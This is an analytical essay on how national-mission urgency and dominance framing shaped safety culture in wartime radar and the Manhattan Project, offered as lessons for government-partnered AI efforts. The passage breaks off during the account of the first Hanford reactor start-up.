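# How National-Mission Framing Changes Safety Culture in Government-Partnered AI Efforts

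## National missions, safety culture and how to compare them

National-mission framing presents a technical project as a duty to the nation, one whose delay or failure would harm the country. Governments have framed wartime radar, the atomic bomb and the Moon landing this way, and some now frame artificial intelligence this way too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) picks out two precedents for a possible American national AI project: the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo program, which put astronauts on the Moon. People on such projects handle serious hazards and must decide how much testing is enough while their superiors insist that the country cannot wait. That pressure may affect whether they accept more risk, whether they can still object, and whether a safety reviewer can still stop the work.

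In AI, the question arises mostly in partnerships where a government and an AI company jointly build, test or deploy AI systems. The main kinds are military contracts, science programs at national laboratories, and government testing of companies' models for dangerous abilities.

### Urgency and dominance

The message usually has two parts. Urgency framing is the claim that time is short. Dominance framing is the claim that the country must beat a rival or keep it behind. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), collects recent American examples of both. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said that in military AI "speed wins", and the White House opened its AI Action Plan by declaring a race for "global dominance".

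A national mission can appeal to urgency or dominance alone. A government that wants a vaccine during an epidemic can plead urgency without a rival, and one that wants its submarines to stay quieter than a neighbor's for forty years can plead dominance without a deadline. Urgency ends with the emergency, but the pursuit of dominance can continue indefinitely. Arbel and Tokson argue that the space race had a clear endpoint, planting a flag on the Moon, while competition in AI has none. If they are right, officials can always point to a rival close behind, and as long as they do, every delay will seem to put the country's lead at risk.

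Neither claim has to be true to have effects. Political theorists of the Copenhagen School call the strong form of this "securitization". Under the definition in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), someone presents an issue as an immediate and existential threat, and an audience must accept the claim before it can justify emergency measures. The threat may be real, exaggerated or absent. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) treats the risks of race talk separately from the risks of an actual race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that "US-associated actors" had constructed nearly all of the story that China is racing America to superintelligence. But the paper adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

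### What travels with the framing

A national mission is often also a crash program, a project that a government gives exceptional money, priority and authority so that it will finish fast. This makes the effect of the framing hard to isolate, because crash programs tend to combine a real deadline, extra money, secrecy and military command, any of which could change safety practice on its own.

Outside events, such as an enemy offensive, can set a deadline regardless of how a project is framed. Money is easier to measure. Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compared the two efforts with the energy research that followed the oil shocks of the 1970s. Live Science's *Obama's Energy Plan Faces Tough Road, History Suggests* reported the figures. The Manhattan Project spent about $4.4 billion a year in 2008 dollars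 and Apollo $7 billion, and each took 0.4% of American output in its peak years. Energy research got slightly less than $3.4 billion a year after the initial shock and never passed 0.1% of output. So a national emergency does not always bring a crash budget, and a crash budget need not harm safety, since it can pay for spare hardware, a second design and more tests.

Secrecy directly limits dissent because people cannot object to a hazard they don't know about. Military command makes objecting riskier, since refusing an order is more serious than arguing with a manager.

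When safety practice loosens during a national mission, the framing is one possible cause among several. The best evidence that the framing was responsible would be a record of someone citing the national stakes as the reason for skipping a check. A program whose leaders changed the message while the budget and secrecy stayed the same would be nearly as good.

### Safety culture and its visible signs

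Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats hazards when safety conflicts with other goals. The term dates from the international review of the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. The standard definition comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety Culture* (1991), which describes it as the characteristics and attitudes which establish that, as an overriding priority, safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". That definition covered only nuclear plants, but by 2016 the agency had widened it to protection and safety in general, according to ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019).

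The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) defines a good safety culture as one in which leaders and staff "emphasize safety over competing goals", such as production, schedule and cost. The mention of competing goals makes the definition useful for national missions, because observers learn little about an organization when the safe course is also the fast one.

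Attitudes are hard to observe, and people describe their own favorably. The IAEA's advisers expected every organization that read their advice to answer "But this is what we do already", so they listed tangible signs of safety culture. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise treats performance as something inspectors can track and leaves values to the organizations. Historians also have to judge by performance, using files instead of inspections. Three things are documented well enough to compare across programs.

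**Risk tolerance** is the chance and size of harm that decision-makers accept in order to proceed. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, distinguish it from a risk threshold, the level of exposure above which someone must act. They take both ideas from Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later pioneered risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in routine living. A change in tolerance is easy to spot when there is a written limit like that; otherwise the evidence has to come from waived tests, relaxed limits, or a launch with a fault that would have stopped an earlier one. Tolerance can also rise without any decision, through the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known fault as normal because it has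 not yet caused a disaster. Greater danger alone is weak evidence of higher tolerance, since a harder project can be more dangerous even if its managers are as cautious as before.

Starr cared about who chose the limit on risk as well as how high it was. He held that in a democracy, the technologist measures the risk and others decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an arms race has let AI companies do both.

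**Dissent** is an objection by someone inside a project or its contractors to how, or whether, it proceeds. ISHN's *Defining a safety conscious work environment* gives a version of the nuclear industry's working description of a workplace that tolerates dissent. In such a workplace, managers encourage concerns, review them promptly, rank them by potential significance and report back to whoever raised them. Most of this can be checked afterwards by looking up whether anyone wrote the objection down, how long the answer took and what happened to the objector's career. A fall in the number of objections is much harder to interpret, because staff may be frightened, they may believe in the mission, secrecy may have kept the hazard from them, or the hazard may have shrunk.

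**Safety review** is an examination of hazards before a step is taken. Its strength depends largely on whether the reviewers can block the step. The IAEA asks for fresh judgment from people "outside the normal chain of command" and for internal safety units that report to senior management. An independent technical authority is stronger. It owns the technical requirements, can refuse exceptions to them, and does not answer to the manager who owns the schedule. Signs of weakening include managers holding a review after they have decided, moving a reviewer under the schedule's owner, and downgrading findings from binding to advisory. The best sign that reviewers have real power is a date on which they refused and the work waited. If a review has never stopped anything, the project may have been well run or the review may be a formality, and the paperwork can look the same in both cases.

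### When to wait for another test

Caution is not always right, because testing takes time and delay can do harm. More testing is worth waiting for if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the harm the delay would cause. American courts have used a similar rule since *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that liability for skipping a precaution depends on whether its burden, B, is less than the probability of injury, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. He counted the bargee's confinement aboard as a burden, writing that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison".

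Suppose a failure would cause 1,000 units of harm, in whatever measure the parties agree on. A project that proceeds today has a 5% chance of failing, and six months of tests would cut that to 2%. Expected harm would fall from 50 units to 20, so the tests are worth doing if the delay causes less than 30 units of harm, or 5 a month. At 3 units a month, the delay would cause 18 units and the project should test first. At 10 a month, it would cause 60 and the project should proceed.

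Delay can do serious harm. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) asked how much risk of approving an ineffective treatment a drug regulator should accept. The conventional limit is 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, their example of a terminal illness with no existing therapy, they put the best limit at 27.9%, because patients die while the regulator waits. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they found that even 2.5% was too lax. An official who says the country cannot wait may therefore be right, but that depends on how much harm delay would do, and officials seldom give an estimate. When Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not reliably do what people intend, he gave no estimate of either risk.

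National-mission framing can change the answer without changing any facts about the project. Officials can raise the stated loss from delay, or lower the estimated chance of failure, since confidence is part of the mood of a national mission. They can also ignore harm to others, such as residents downwind or people in another country. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a formal model of racing AI companies partly on this omission, with each company bearing only part of the hazard its own speed adds. The table starts from the case in which testing is correct and each month of delay means a loss of 3 units.

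| What the decision-makers believe | Harm the tests appear to prevent | Apparent cost of six months | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true figures | 30 | 18 | Test |
| Delay costs 10 a month | 30 | 60 | Proceed |
| The chance of failure is 2.5%, and tests would cut it to 1% | 15 | 18 | Proceed |
| Only half of the harm matters | 15 | 18 | Proceed |
| Delay costs 4 a month, tests would cut the chance from 4.5% to 1.8%, and 85% of the harm matters | 23 | 24 | Proceed |

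The last row is the most worrying. Its three errors are small, and none would reverse the decision alone. Three people in three offices could each make one in good faith, and a later inquiry would find that nobody had said anything outrageous.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the other extreme, where policymakers who equate AI leadership with national security turn ordinary choices into "binary questions of national survival". If any delay might destroy the nation, the possible harm from delay has no limit, so weighing it against the benefits of a test always favors skipping the test.

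The rule has weaknesses too, including its assumption that the tests work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) stresses that extra time is valuable only if safety research uses it to improve protection, and that a system already in use remains dangerous during the delay. Tests can also be shorter than six months. Even if each month of delay loses 10 units, one month of tests that cut the chance of failure from 5% to 3.5% would save 15. Managers who hear only that there is no time are liable to drop the short test along with the long one.

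The comparison also depends on whose harm is counted. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) deliberately counts only people alive now. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, if it goes well. On those figures, launching it at once raises their life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone exceeds roughly 97%. Including future generations would give extinction far more weight. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on whom he counts and on the assumed 1,400 years.

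### What a handful of cases can show

There have been few national missions. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organizations learn when experience is this scarce. Suppose ten programs skip their tests and each has a 5% chance of failure, while ten others test first and each has a 2% chance. The chance that all ten succeed is about 82% for the programs that tested and about 60% for those that did not, so a spotless record is the most likely result of either policy. A success or a single disaster is therefore only weak evidence of whether the decision behind it was sound.

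The surviving sample is also skewed toward famous cases such as the bomb, the Moon landing and Chernobyl. Few books cover rushed projects that muddled through, or careful ones that finished late and hurt nobody. *Perspective—Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* lists wishful thinking and reliance on prior beliefs among the common reactions to rare events, which should concern anyone who reads the Apollo files with a conclusion already in mind.

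The hardest problem is the lack of a control case. No second Manhattan Project had the same physicists, budget and secrecy without the belief that the country's survival was at stake. The closest substitutes are comparisons within one program before and after the pressure changed, and comparisons between programs under similar pressure whose reviewers had different powers. Records from the time deserve more weight than memoirs, because memoir writers knew how things turned out.

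Findings about particular hazards will probably transfer badly to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars largely agreed that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon. A bomb project had a test date and a small set of things that could go wrong that day, while an AI company can revise a model many times and may never learn all the ways people use it. Findings about people under pressure, such as whether an engineer speaks up and whether a manager listens, are more likely to transfer.

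## Wartime radar, 1935 to 1945

Radar finds an aircraft by sending out radio waves and timing the echo. In the mid-1930s Britain had no reliable way to spot bombers far out at sea, and in a 1934 exercise most of the bombers in a mock raid on London got through without meeting a fighter. Albert Rowe, an assistant at the Air Ministry, warned his chief that without new help from science the country would probably lose any war that started within ten years. War started five years later. Its timing depended on Hitler and nobody in London could change it, so the urgency in this case was real.

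Linda Hall Library's *Robert Watson-Watt* gives February 12, 1935, as the date of the physicist's reply to the government's air defense committee, led by the chemist Henry Tizard. Only two weeks later, a bomber flew past a BBC transmitter at Daventry while Watson-Watt and a colleague sat in a van and watched its echo on a screen. The test convinced Tizard, and the work received funding.

### The third-best rule

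Watson-Watt advised giving the forces the third-best equipment to go on with, because "the second best comes too late, the best never comes". He called this the "Cult of the Imperfect", in a passage that the International Churchill Society (2022) quotes, and admitted that he had followed it unconsciously at first. He came up with the slogan later, when he already knew that the approach had worked.

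Still, the early decisions fit it. According to a trade column in Engineering News (2016), he insisted on transmitters and receivers that were already on sale, because his team had no time to develop new ones. The result was Chain Home, a line of coastal stations that worked at long wavelengths and needed tall fixed masts. Battle of Britain 1940's *Chain Home (AMES Type 1) Radar Stations*, an enthusiasts' page, gives the wavelength as 10 to 13.5 meters and the range as up to 120 miles for high-flying aircraft, but low-flying aircraft could pass below the coverage. Additional stations, called Chain Home Low, used a wavelength of 1.5 meters and could detect low aircraft up to 50 miles away. The same page lists 22 Chain Home stations and 30 Chain Home Low stations in July 1940, so something better did arrive in time, but it was added to a chain that was already working.

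The rule lowered the standard of performance but did not tell anyone to skip tests. Three stations took part in an air exercise in 1937, and Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* credits its success with securing the chain's future. *The Battle of Barking Creek* (Black, 2020) adds that Fighter Command, the force that defended Britain's skies, practiced with the whole warning system in the summers of 1938 and 1939. Fighter Command also kept its human observers and searchlights. If a station missed a raid, the defenders were therefore about as well off as they would have been without the station, so an imperfect set was fairly safe to field. A false report was more dangerous, because armed fighters would go up to meet a raid that wasn't there.

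### Barking Creek

That happened on September 6, 1939, three days into the war. A searchlight battery in the Thames Estuary heard an unidentified aircraft above thick fog. Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, said in 1954 that it had been a Dutch civilian plane. Twelve Hurricane fighters took off at 6:30 to investigate. The radar station at Canewdon had an electronic block to suppress echoes from behind the masts, so that it would show only aircraft out at sea. The block had failed, and the Hurricanes appeared on the screen as a raid coming in from the east. Controllers sent up more fighters, which looked like more raiders. By Black's count, 116 aircraft took off that morning.

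Spitfires then attacked two Hurricanes that were trailing their squadron. Pilot Officer Montagu Hulton-Harrop became the first RAF fighter pilot killed in the war. The other pilot, Frank Rose, crash-landed unhurt.

The radar fault at Canewdon was only one of several causes, and the RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1939* also treats it that way. The sets that would have marked friendly aircraft on the radar screen were badly behind schedule. The flight leader, Adolph Malan, ordered the attack and said he then called it off by radio, but his pilots never heard him. Black suspects that "pipsqueak" blocked the call. This device let ground stations track a fighter by taking over its radio for 14 seconds in every minute. If Malan's aircraft carried one, a short call made at a random moment had roughly a one-in-four chance of being lost, which makes the theory no more than possible.

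The Canewdon fault was supposed to have been fixed earlier in 1939, and nobody found that it had persisted until a week after the shooting. A court martial still tried the two Spitfire pilots in secret that October, and acquitted both. The evidence seems to have focused on whether they should have recognized a Hurricane.

If any decision deserves blame for Hulton-Harrop's death, it is probably the one not to check a known fault at one station, rather than the third-best rule. Britain did follow that rule by switching on detection before it could reliably tell friend from foe. But the identification sets were still not in full use when the Battle of Britain began the following summer, so waiting for them would have left the country without radar warning then too. Checking the fault would have taken far less time, and there is no sign that anyone cited the war as a reason for not checking it.

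### The loss of Halifax V9977

H2S was a bomber radar that drew a rough map of the ground on a screen, so that the crew could find a city at night or through cloud. Churchill gave it the highest national priority. Bernard Lovell, the physicist who led the work at the government's radar laboratory, the Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE), recalled the haste in a 2007 interview, Web of Stories' *Continued testing with the Halifax and tragedy strikes*. The government ordered 200 sets from the electronics company EMI while the prototype was still crude.

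The priority could also override objections. When Lovell's team asked to hang an eight-foot radar dome under the Halifax, a new heavy bomber, its chief designer was outraged because the dome would slow the aircraft. The team had orders not to tell him what the dome was for, but the Halifax was fitted with it anyway.

By June 1942 the Halifax V9977 carried the only H2S radar set built around the cavity magnetron, a secret device that generated powerful, very short radio waves. On Sunday, June 7, EMI's engineers wanted to see it work. *The Inventor of Stereo* (Alexander, 1999) names eleven people aboard: Pilot Officer Berrington and his crew of four; Squadron Leader Sansom from Bomber Command; Pilot Officer Vincent and the 24-year-old Geoffrey Hensby from Lovell's group; and Alan Blumlein, the EMI engineer who had invented stereo recording, with his colleagues Cecil Browne and Frank Blythen.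 Lovell and Sam Curran had each given up a seat to one of the EMI men, and Curran had also lent Blumlein his flying suit. Another EMI engineer, Felix Trott, got tired of the delays and cycled off for tea, and the aircraft left before he returned.

Berrington stopped once, at the end of the runway, because the radar had lost power. Two technicians climbed aboard, tightened a loose socket while all four engines ran, and got out. About ninety minutes after takeoff, a fire in the starboard outer engine burned through the wing, and V9977 rolled over and crashed in a field in the Wye Valley, killing everyone aboard.

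The official inquiry reported on July 1, 1942. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the inquiry blamed a tappet nut that an RAF fitter had not tightened properly. The nut holds the adjustment of a tappet, a part that helps open an engine valve. In a 1980s reconstruction by W. H. Sleigh, a retired government engineer, the nut worked loose, a valve broke, and the mixture of fuel and air escaped and caught fire.

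Whether haste caused the crash depends partly on when the fitter worked on the engine, and the accounts disagree. The Bureau's summary dates the work to about three hours before the crash, which would mean a mechanic worked on the engine that Sunday while an impatient party waited. Alexander, who used a maintenance worker's notebook, dates the last routine tappet adjustment to between May 25 and June 1, with 6 hours and 40 minutes of flying afterwards. His version is more detailed and probably better. The schedule could still be to blame, because the laboratory's aircraft had just moved to a new airfield under orders to finish by the end of May, and Alexander thinks the disruption may have been fatal to V9977.

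However, the adjustment was itself a precaution. Rolls-Royce had changed the tappet settings because tappets tended to loosen in service, and on an engine already in use the change meant undoing and retightening 48 nuts. RAF Pathfinders' *Bennett and the Development of H2S* even suggests that the airfield did too much maintenance. Every extra inspection gave a tired fitter another chance to leave something loose.

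Urgency is easier to see in the conditions that turned an engine fire into eleven deaths. Berrington had more than 3,300 flying hours, but only about 14 and a half in Halifaxes, and his second pilot had no Halifax hours. The main fuel cocks were in the middle of the fuselage, far from the cockpit, and Alexander writes that the pressing need for bombers left little attention for such flaws. Nobody limited how many of the program's key people could fly with its only working magnetron set. Sending the EMI men up one at a time would have added a few days at most, and two of them would have survived even if the first flight had crashed.

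### Downing Street and the next deadline

Lovell assumed that H2S was finished, but three days after the crash he saw the deaths as a reason to continue. He wrote to his wife that the survivors had to do a tremendous job "to make up for that enormous sacrifice".

A few weeks later Churchill called Lovell to a meeting with ministers and the head of Bomber Command. In Web of Stories' *A meeting with Winston Churchill and Robert Renwick*, Lovell recalls that Churchill demanded two squadrons with H2S by October. Isaac Shoenberg, the head of research at EMI, said the company could not possibly build 200 sets by then. Churchill answered, "we don't have objections in this room". Lovell pointed out that they had just lost the only set. Churchill told him that thirty bombers had been lost over Cologne the night before, and sent him to an anteroom to work out how to do it.

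Lovell told this story 65 years later, and some of the details are probably wrong. The famous raid on Cologne, for example, took place on the night of May 30, well before the meeting. Lovell's foreword to Alexander's book dates the first use of H2S over enemy territory to the end of January 1943, so the objectors were right about October.

Churchill also put an industrialist, Robert Renwick, in charge of removing obstacles and had him report directly to Downing Street. Renwick telephoned Lovell nearly every day to ask whether there were any problems. The program therefore had an excellent channel for reporting missing parts, but none for saying that the deadline was wrong.

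### Sunday Soviets and a feud

TRE's regular meetings had a very different tone. In 1940 Rowe, by then its head, began inviting senior officers to spend Sundays with his scientists. Bournemouth University's *A.P.Rowe and his 'Sunday Soviets'* describes informal gatherings where even the most junior staff could speak, held first in a Swanage hotel and later at the laboratory's new home in Malvern. Officers described what was going wrong in the air, and scientists could tell an air marshal what his equipment would and would not do. The people who made decisions were in the room, so they could adopt a good idea on the spot. The Purbeck Radar Museum Trust credits the meetings with three systems that improved bombing accuracy, including H2S.

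Discussion at the meetings was open, but it was about what worked and what to build next. The meetings were not a safety review, and no one had the job of blocking a dangerous flight. Not every critic fared well under Rowe, either. Edward "Taffy" Bowen, a pioneer of airborne radar, complained that Rowe had given him too little support in 1938, and was passed over when another man became Rowe's deputy. The Bournemouth account does not say that one led to the other.

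Among more senior scientists, the long quarrel between Tizard and Frederick Lindemann shows what happened when a good idea could not settle a disagreement. Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and a close friend of Churchill, joined Tizard's committee in 1935 and fought for more work on infrared detection and on mines dropped in the path of bombers. Two members resigned in 1936 rather than keep working with him, and the air minister re-formed the committee without him. When Churchill became prime minister in 1940, Lindemann became his scientific adviser, and Tizard soon lost his influence.

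They clashed again in 1942, when Lindemann, by now Lord Cherwell, estimated how many Germans bombing could make homeless. Tizard thought the figure about five times too high, and the physicist Patrick Blackett, who had been one of the two to resign, thought it six times too high. The bombing policy went ahead. In *Science and Government* (1961), the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow wrote that people called Tizard a defeatist. Snow clearly admired Tizard, so his portrait of Lindemann needs some discounting. But if people did call Tizard a defeatist, they were treating his objection to an estimate as doubt about winning the war, which is a very direct example of national-mission framing.

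Each man lost when the minister listened to the other. At the Sunday Soviets, a junior scientist did not need a patron, because the next flight would show whether he was right.

### Civilians under contract at MIT

In 1940 a British mission organized by Tizard took the magnetron to the United States. That autumn the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the Radiation Laboratory to develop radar that used it. The money came from the National Defense Research Committee, a civilian body that the engineer Vannevar Bush had persuaded President Roosevelt to create that June.

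Under a contract, the government paid the costs, MIT employed the staff, and the physicist Lee DuBridge ran the laboratory. The army and navy explained what they needed, sent liaison officers and bought the finished equipment, but officers could not give the physicists orders. Bush's committee could start work that neither service had requested. The laboratory grew to nearly 4,000 people under this arrangement and stayed civilian until it closed at the end of 1945.

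The contract mainly reduced what people risked by dissenting. Someone who refused a task could lose a job but did not risk a court martial. The protection had limits, since a young man who left war work could lose his exemption from the draft, and secrecy rules bound civilians too (the next case shows how much that can matter). The contract did little to help objections succeed, and it gave nobody the power to stop a dangerous test.

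During the war, doctors studied one hazard of the work, exposure to radar, after rumors spread that it caused baldness and sterility. The US Navy's L. E. Daily examined exposed laboratory staff in 1943, and two army researchers, Lidman and Cohn, checked the blood of radar workers in 1945. Neither study found harm, but both were small and came too early to detect slow-developing diseases such as cancer, so they were weak evidence that the work was safe.

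### Why criticism survived, and where it stopped

Radar developers got feedback quickly. Lovell and Hensby flew with the magnetron set on a Saturday evening and saw towns at greater range than before, and EMI's engineers were eager to go up the next day. Nobody could keep pretending a set worked when pilots reported that it didn't. But quick feedback teaches people about things that happen often, and V9977's crew had learned a great deal about the radar from its earlier flights without learning anything about the nut.

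The enemy was also visible. German bombers gave officers and scientists a shared test of success, so criticism of a bad radar set could pass as loyalty. Yet Churchill refused objections because of the same enemy. The responses differed because agreeing with a critic usually led to better equipment at the hotel in Swanage, but meant delay in the cabinet room.

Developers also shared the danger, but there is only weak evidence that this made them careful. Lovell flew regularly in V9977, and on its last day the engineers competed for seats. Sharing the risk may have made the scientists more credible to aircrews, but it didn't lead anyone to count the passengers. Habit may also explain part of the openness. IEEE AESS's *History Column Alan Blumlein* quotes a colleague who remembered that Blumlein talked with the most junior staff "as equals", and good laboratories had worked that way before the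 war.

Britain's victory may make these practices look better than they were. Had the Luftwaffe won in 1940, historians might blame the third-best rule for sending Britain to war with a system that directed its fighters at one another. The sources also call for caution, because much of the praise for the Sunday Soviets comes from museums and heritage projects, and Watson-Watt was promoting his own slogan. Credit for the success is also hard to divide. Physics World's *How Britain was saved by radar*, a book review, attributes it to Watson-Watt, Tizard and Dowding together, and Dowding's contribution was a network of telephones, observers and control rooms that made mediocre radar useful.

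Records of the failures, meanwhile, stayed secret. The transcript of the Barking Creek court martial has never surfaced. For decades popular accounts blamed Rose and Hulton-Harrop, who had died, for taking off without permission, until the release of Rose's statement in 2014 showed that he, at least, had been ordered up. The V9977 report went to only a few readers, the photographs of the wreck disappeared, and Blumlein's death remained secret for three years. Without an explanation, his widow and Shoenberg suspected sabotage.

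## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1946

Unlike Britain's radar scientists, who could see enemy bombers overhead, the physicists who wanted an atomic bomb had to guess what the enemy was doing. Chemists in Berlin had discovered in 1938 that a uranium nucleus can split and release energy. Germany then gained control of uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some reactors need. It also still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists in the world. Many of the scientists most alarmed by this were refugees who knew their German rivals personally.

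President Roosevelt approved a serious American effort in October 1941, and the next year the army took charge of it under General Leslie Groves. In Chicago, Arthur Compton's Metallurgical Laboratory worked out how to use nuclear reactors to make plutonium for a bomb. In the Nuclear Museum's *Norman Hilberry’s Interview (1965)*, Compton's deputy, Norman Hilberry, described the mood there as an "everlasting terror of being a day too late".

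### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, at a meeting of theorists in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to Michigan to discuss it with Compton, who was on vacation there.

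*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere depends on how fast the heated gas gains and loses energy. Fusing nitrogen nuclei heat the gas, while its electrons emit X-rays, which carry energy away because air is transparent to them. The safety factor is the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of gain, and the reaction dies out if this factor stays above 1. Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, judged early on that a runaway reaction was extremely unlikely.

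Teller and two colleagues wrote up the full argument in 1946. They deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch. Even so, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, and it got that low only above 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air that far would have taken the complete fission of more than a thousand tons of material, while the first bomb contained about 6 kilograms.

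Before the first bomb test, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, although Compton and Oppenheimer had agreed that experiments were necessary. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured it in the 1950s and found that fusion was less likely than Teller had assumed. Going ahead without the measurement was probably reasonable, because the theorists had used a value close to the worst plausible one.

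The evidence for the famous threshold is much weaker. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of Compton's lines in the article match his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which casts doubt on how much of the interview took place. Bethe rejected the number, writing that ignition was "simply impossible". The number's origin is also unclear, since the calculation compares two rates and does not produce a probability.

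If Compton did set that limit of three chances in a million, it was strict compared with the yearly risk that Chauncey Starr later proposed as the ceiling for nuclear power, which was about thirty times higher. But the catastrophe would have killed everyone at once. With 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of that amounts to about 6,900 expected deaths, not counting later generations.

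Compton also told Buck that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. By this account, even he thought one hazard mattered more than the race. The question also stayed open longer than the theorists liked. One of them, Robert Serber, later complained that it had got into a document sent to Washington and that officials kept asking about it. It helped that the check took only a few theorists some weeks and held up no factory.

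### The tolerance dose and the Trinity test

For ordinary radiation, the project's doctors relied on a "tolerance dose", the amount they believed a healthy worker could absorb every day without injury. An American advisory committee had set it at 0.1 roentgen a day in 1934, based on experience with X-rays and radium in hospitals. Robert Stone, who ran the health division in Chicago, and Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, kept that limit. It allowed about 30 roentgens in a working year, roughly six times the modern American limit for radiation workers. The evidence behind it came from too few people to reveal a small rise in cancer.

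The limit for plutonium became stricter despite the project's urgency. Plutonium was so new that the doctors based their first limit, 5 micrograms in the body, on a comparison with radium. They cut it to 1 microgram in 1945, after animal experiments suggested that plutonium was more harmful than they had thought. But workers gained some protection at the expense of 18 hospital patients, whom project doctors injected with plutonium between 1945 and 1947 to get human data, mostly without meaningful consent.

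The doctors could only advise Groves, who made the decisions. Their limited influence became clear in the preparations for Trinity, the first bomb test, held in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Only about a month before the test, two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned that radioactive dust could endanger nearby communities. When James Nolan, a Los Alamos doctor, brought Groves a plan for evacuating them, Groves asked whether he was a propagandist for the Hearst newspapers, but then agreed to keep soldiers and trucks ready.

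The date of the Trinity test was hard to move because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and Washington wanted a result by then. The project's forecaster, Jack Hubbard, preferred a later day with better weather, but the test was delayed only about ninety minutes, while a thunderstorm passed.

The cloud drifted northeast. About 20 miles away, monitors measured roughly 15 roentgens an hour in a ravine, enough to exceed a worker's daily limit in 24 seconds. The next day they found a family living nearby on a ranch that the planners had missed. The army evacuated nobody, and it told the newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded. Five days after the test, Warren wrote to Groves that the site was too small for another such explosion and proposed using a site with no residents within 150 miles.

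Warren's advice was good, but he gave it after the ranchers had breathed the dust. Warning them beforehand would have caused little delay, but it would have put the project's secrecy at risk.

### DuPont's extra tubes

To make plutonium in quantity, the government hired the chemical company DuPont to build and run reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. Each was a huge block of graphite pierced by aluminum tubes. The tubes held uranium slugs, and river water flowed past the slugs to cool them. The Chicago physicists had designed the reactor, and some resented handing it over. Hilberry recalled that they feared losing a day here and a day there to polished engineering.

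The reactor's design left little margin for sustaining a chain reaction, which continues only if each fission causes, on average, at least one more. The amount by which that average exceeds 1 is the reactor's surplus. Water, aluminum and instruments all reduce the surplus by absorbing neutrons, the particles that cause fission. In the Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, the DuPont chemist put the total surplus at about 2%. Chicago's calculations called for around 1,500 tubes, but DuPont wanted 2,004, which meant filling in the corners of the block.

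Babcock and John Wheeler, a physicist Compton had lent to DuPont, had been pressing for more surplus. Wheeler worried that some product of fission might absorb neutrons and slow or stop the reaction. They tried to check this on a smaller reactor at Oak Ridge, but its operators had not calibrated their instruments for this test. Babcock had enough authority to insist but chose not to, to avoid making enemies, and he never knew whether that was the right decision.

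The decision was urgent because the steel shield blocks were nearly ready to ship, and drilling more holes in them at Hanford would be impractical. On a Saturday afternoon, Babcock spent about twenty minutes explaining the problem to the managers responsible for production. They were only half convinced, but they asked the factory how long the change would take and accepted the delay of about a week. Babcock was unpopular with them for several weeks.

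Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the extra tubes. A DuPont engineer's verse, reproduced in the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*, credits George Graves, the assistant technical director, who demanded "stuff to spare" in case the physicists had missed something. In the Nuclear Museum's *George Graves's Interview*, Graves said there was "some mythology" about the tubes. He remembered that Chicago had asked for a late change, and that DuPont made it while insisting on a 10% safety margin. Hilberry credited Wheeler's worrying. Bankoff's *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (2004) names Hood Worthington, the head of DuPont's design effort, and calls a one-third margin normal practice in chemical engineering. One of the Chicago designers said in an interview excerpted on the Nuclear Museum site that "we didn't make a big fuss". Since the worry came from Wheeler, a physicist, the popular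 story of wise engineers overruling rash physicists is too simple.

The first reactor started on September 26, 1944, but began to lose power within hours of reaching a significant level. The operators pulled out all the control rods, which absorb neutrons, but the reaction kept fading. Hilberry remembered fears of a water leak or sabotage, and technicians scraped the tubes to look for a poison. Around midnight, while shut down, the reactor began to recover.

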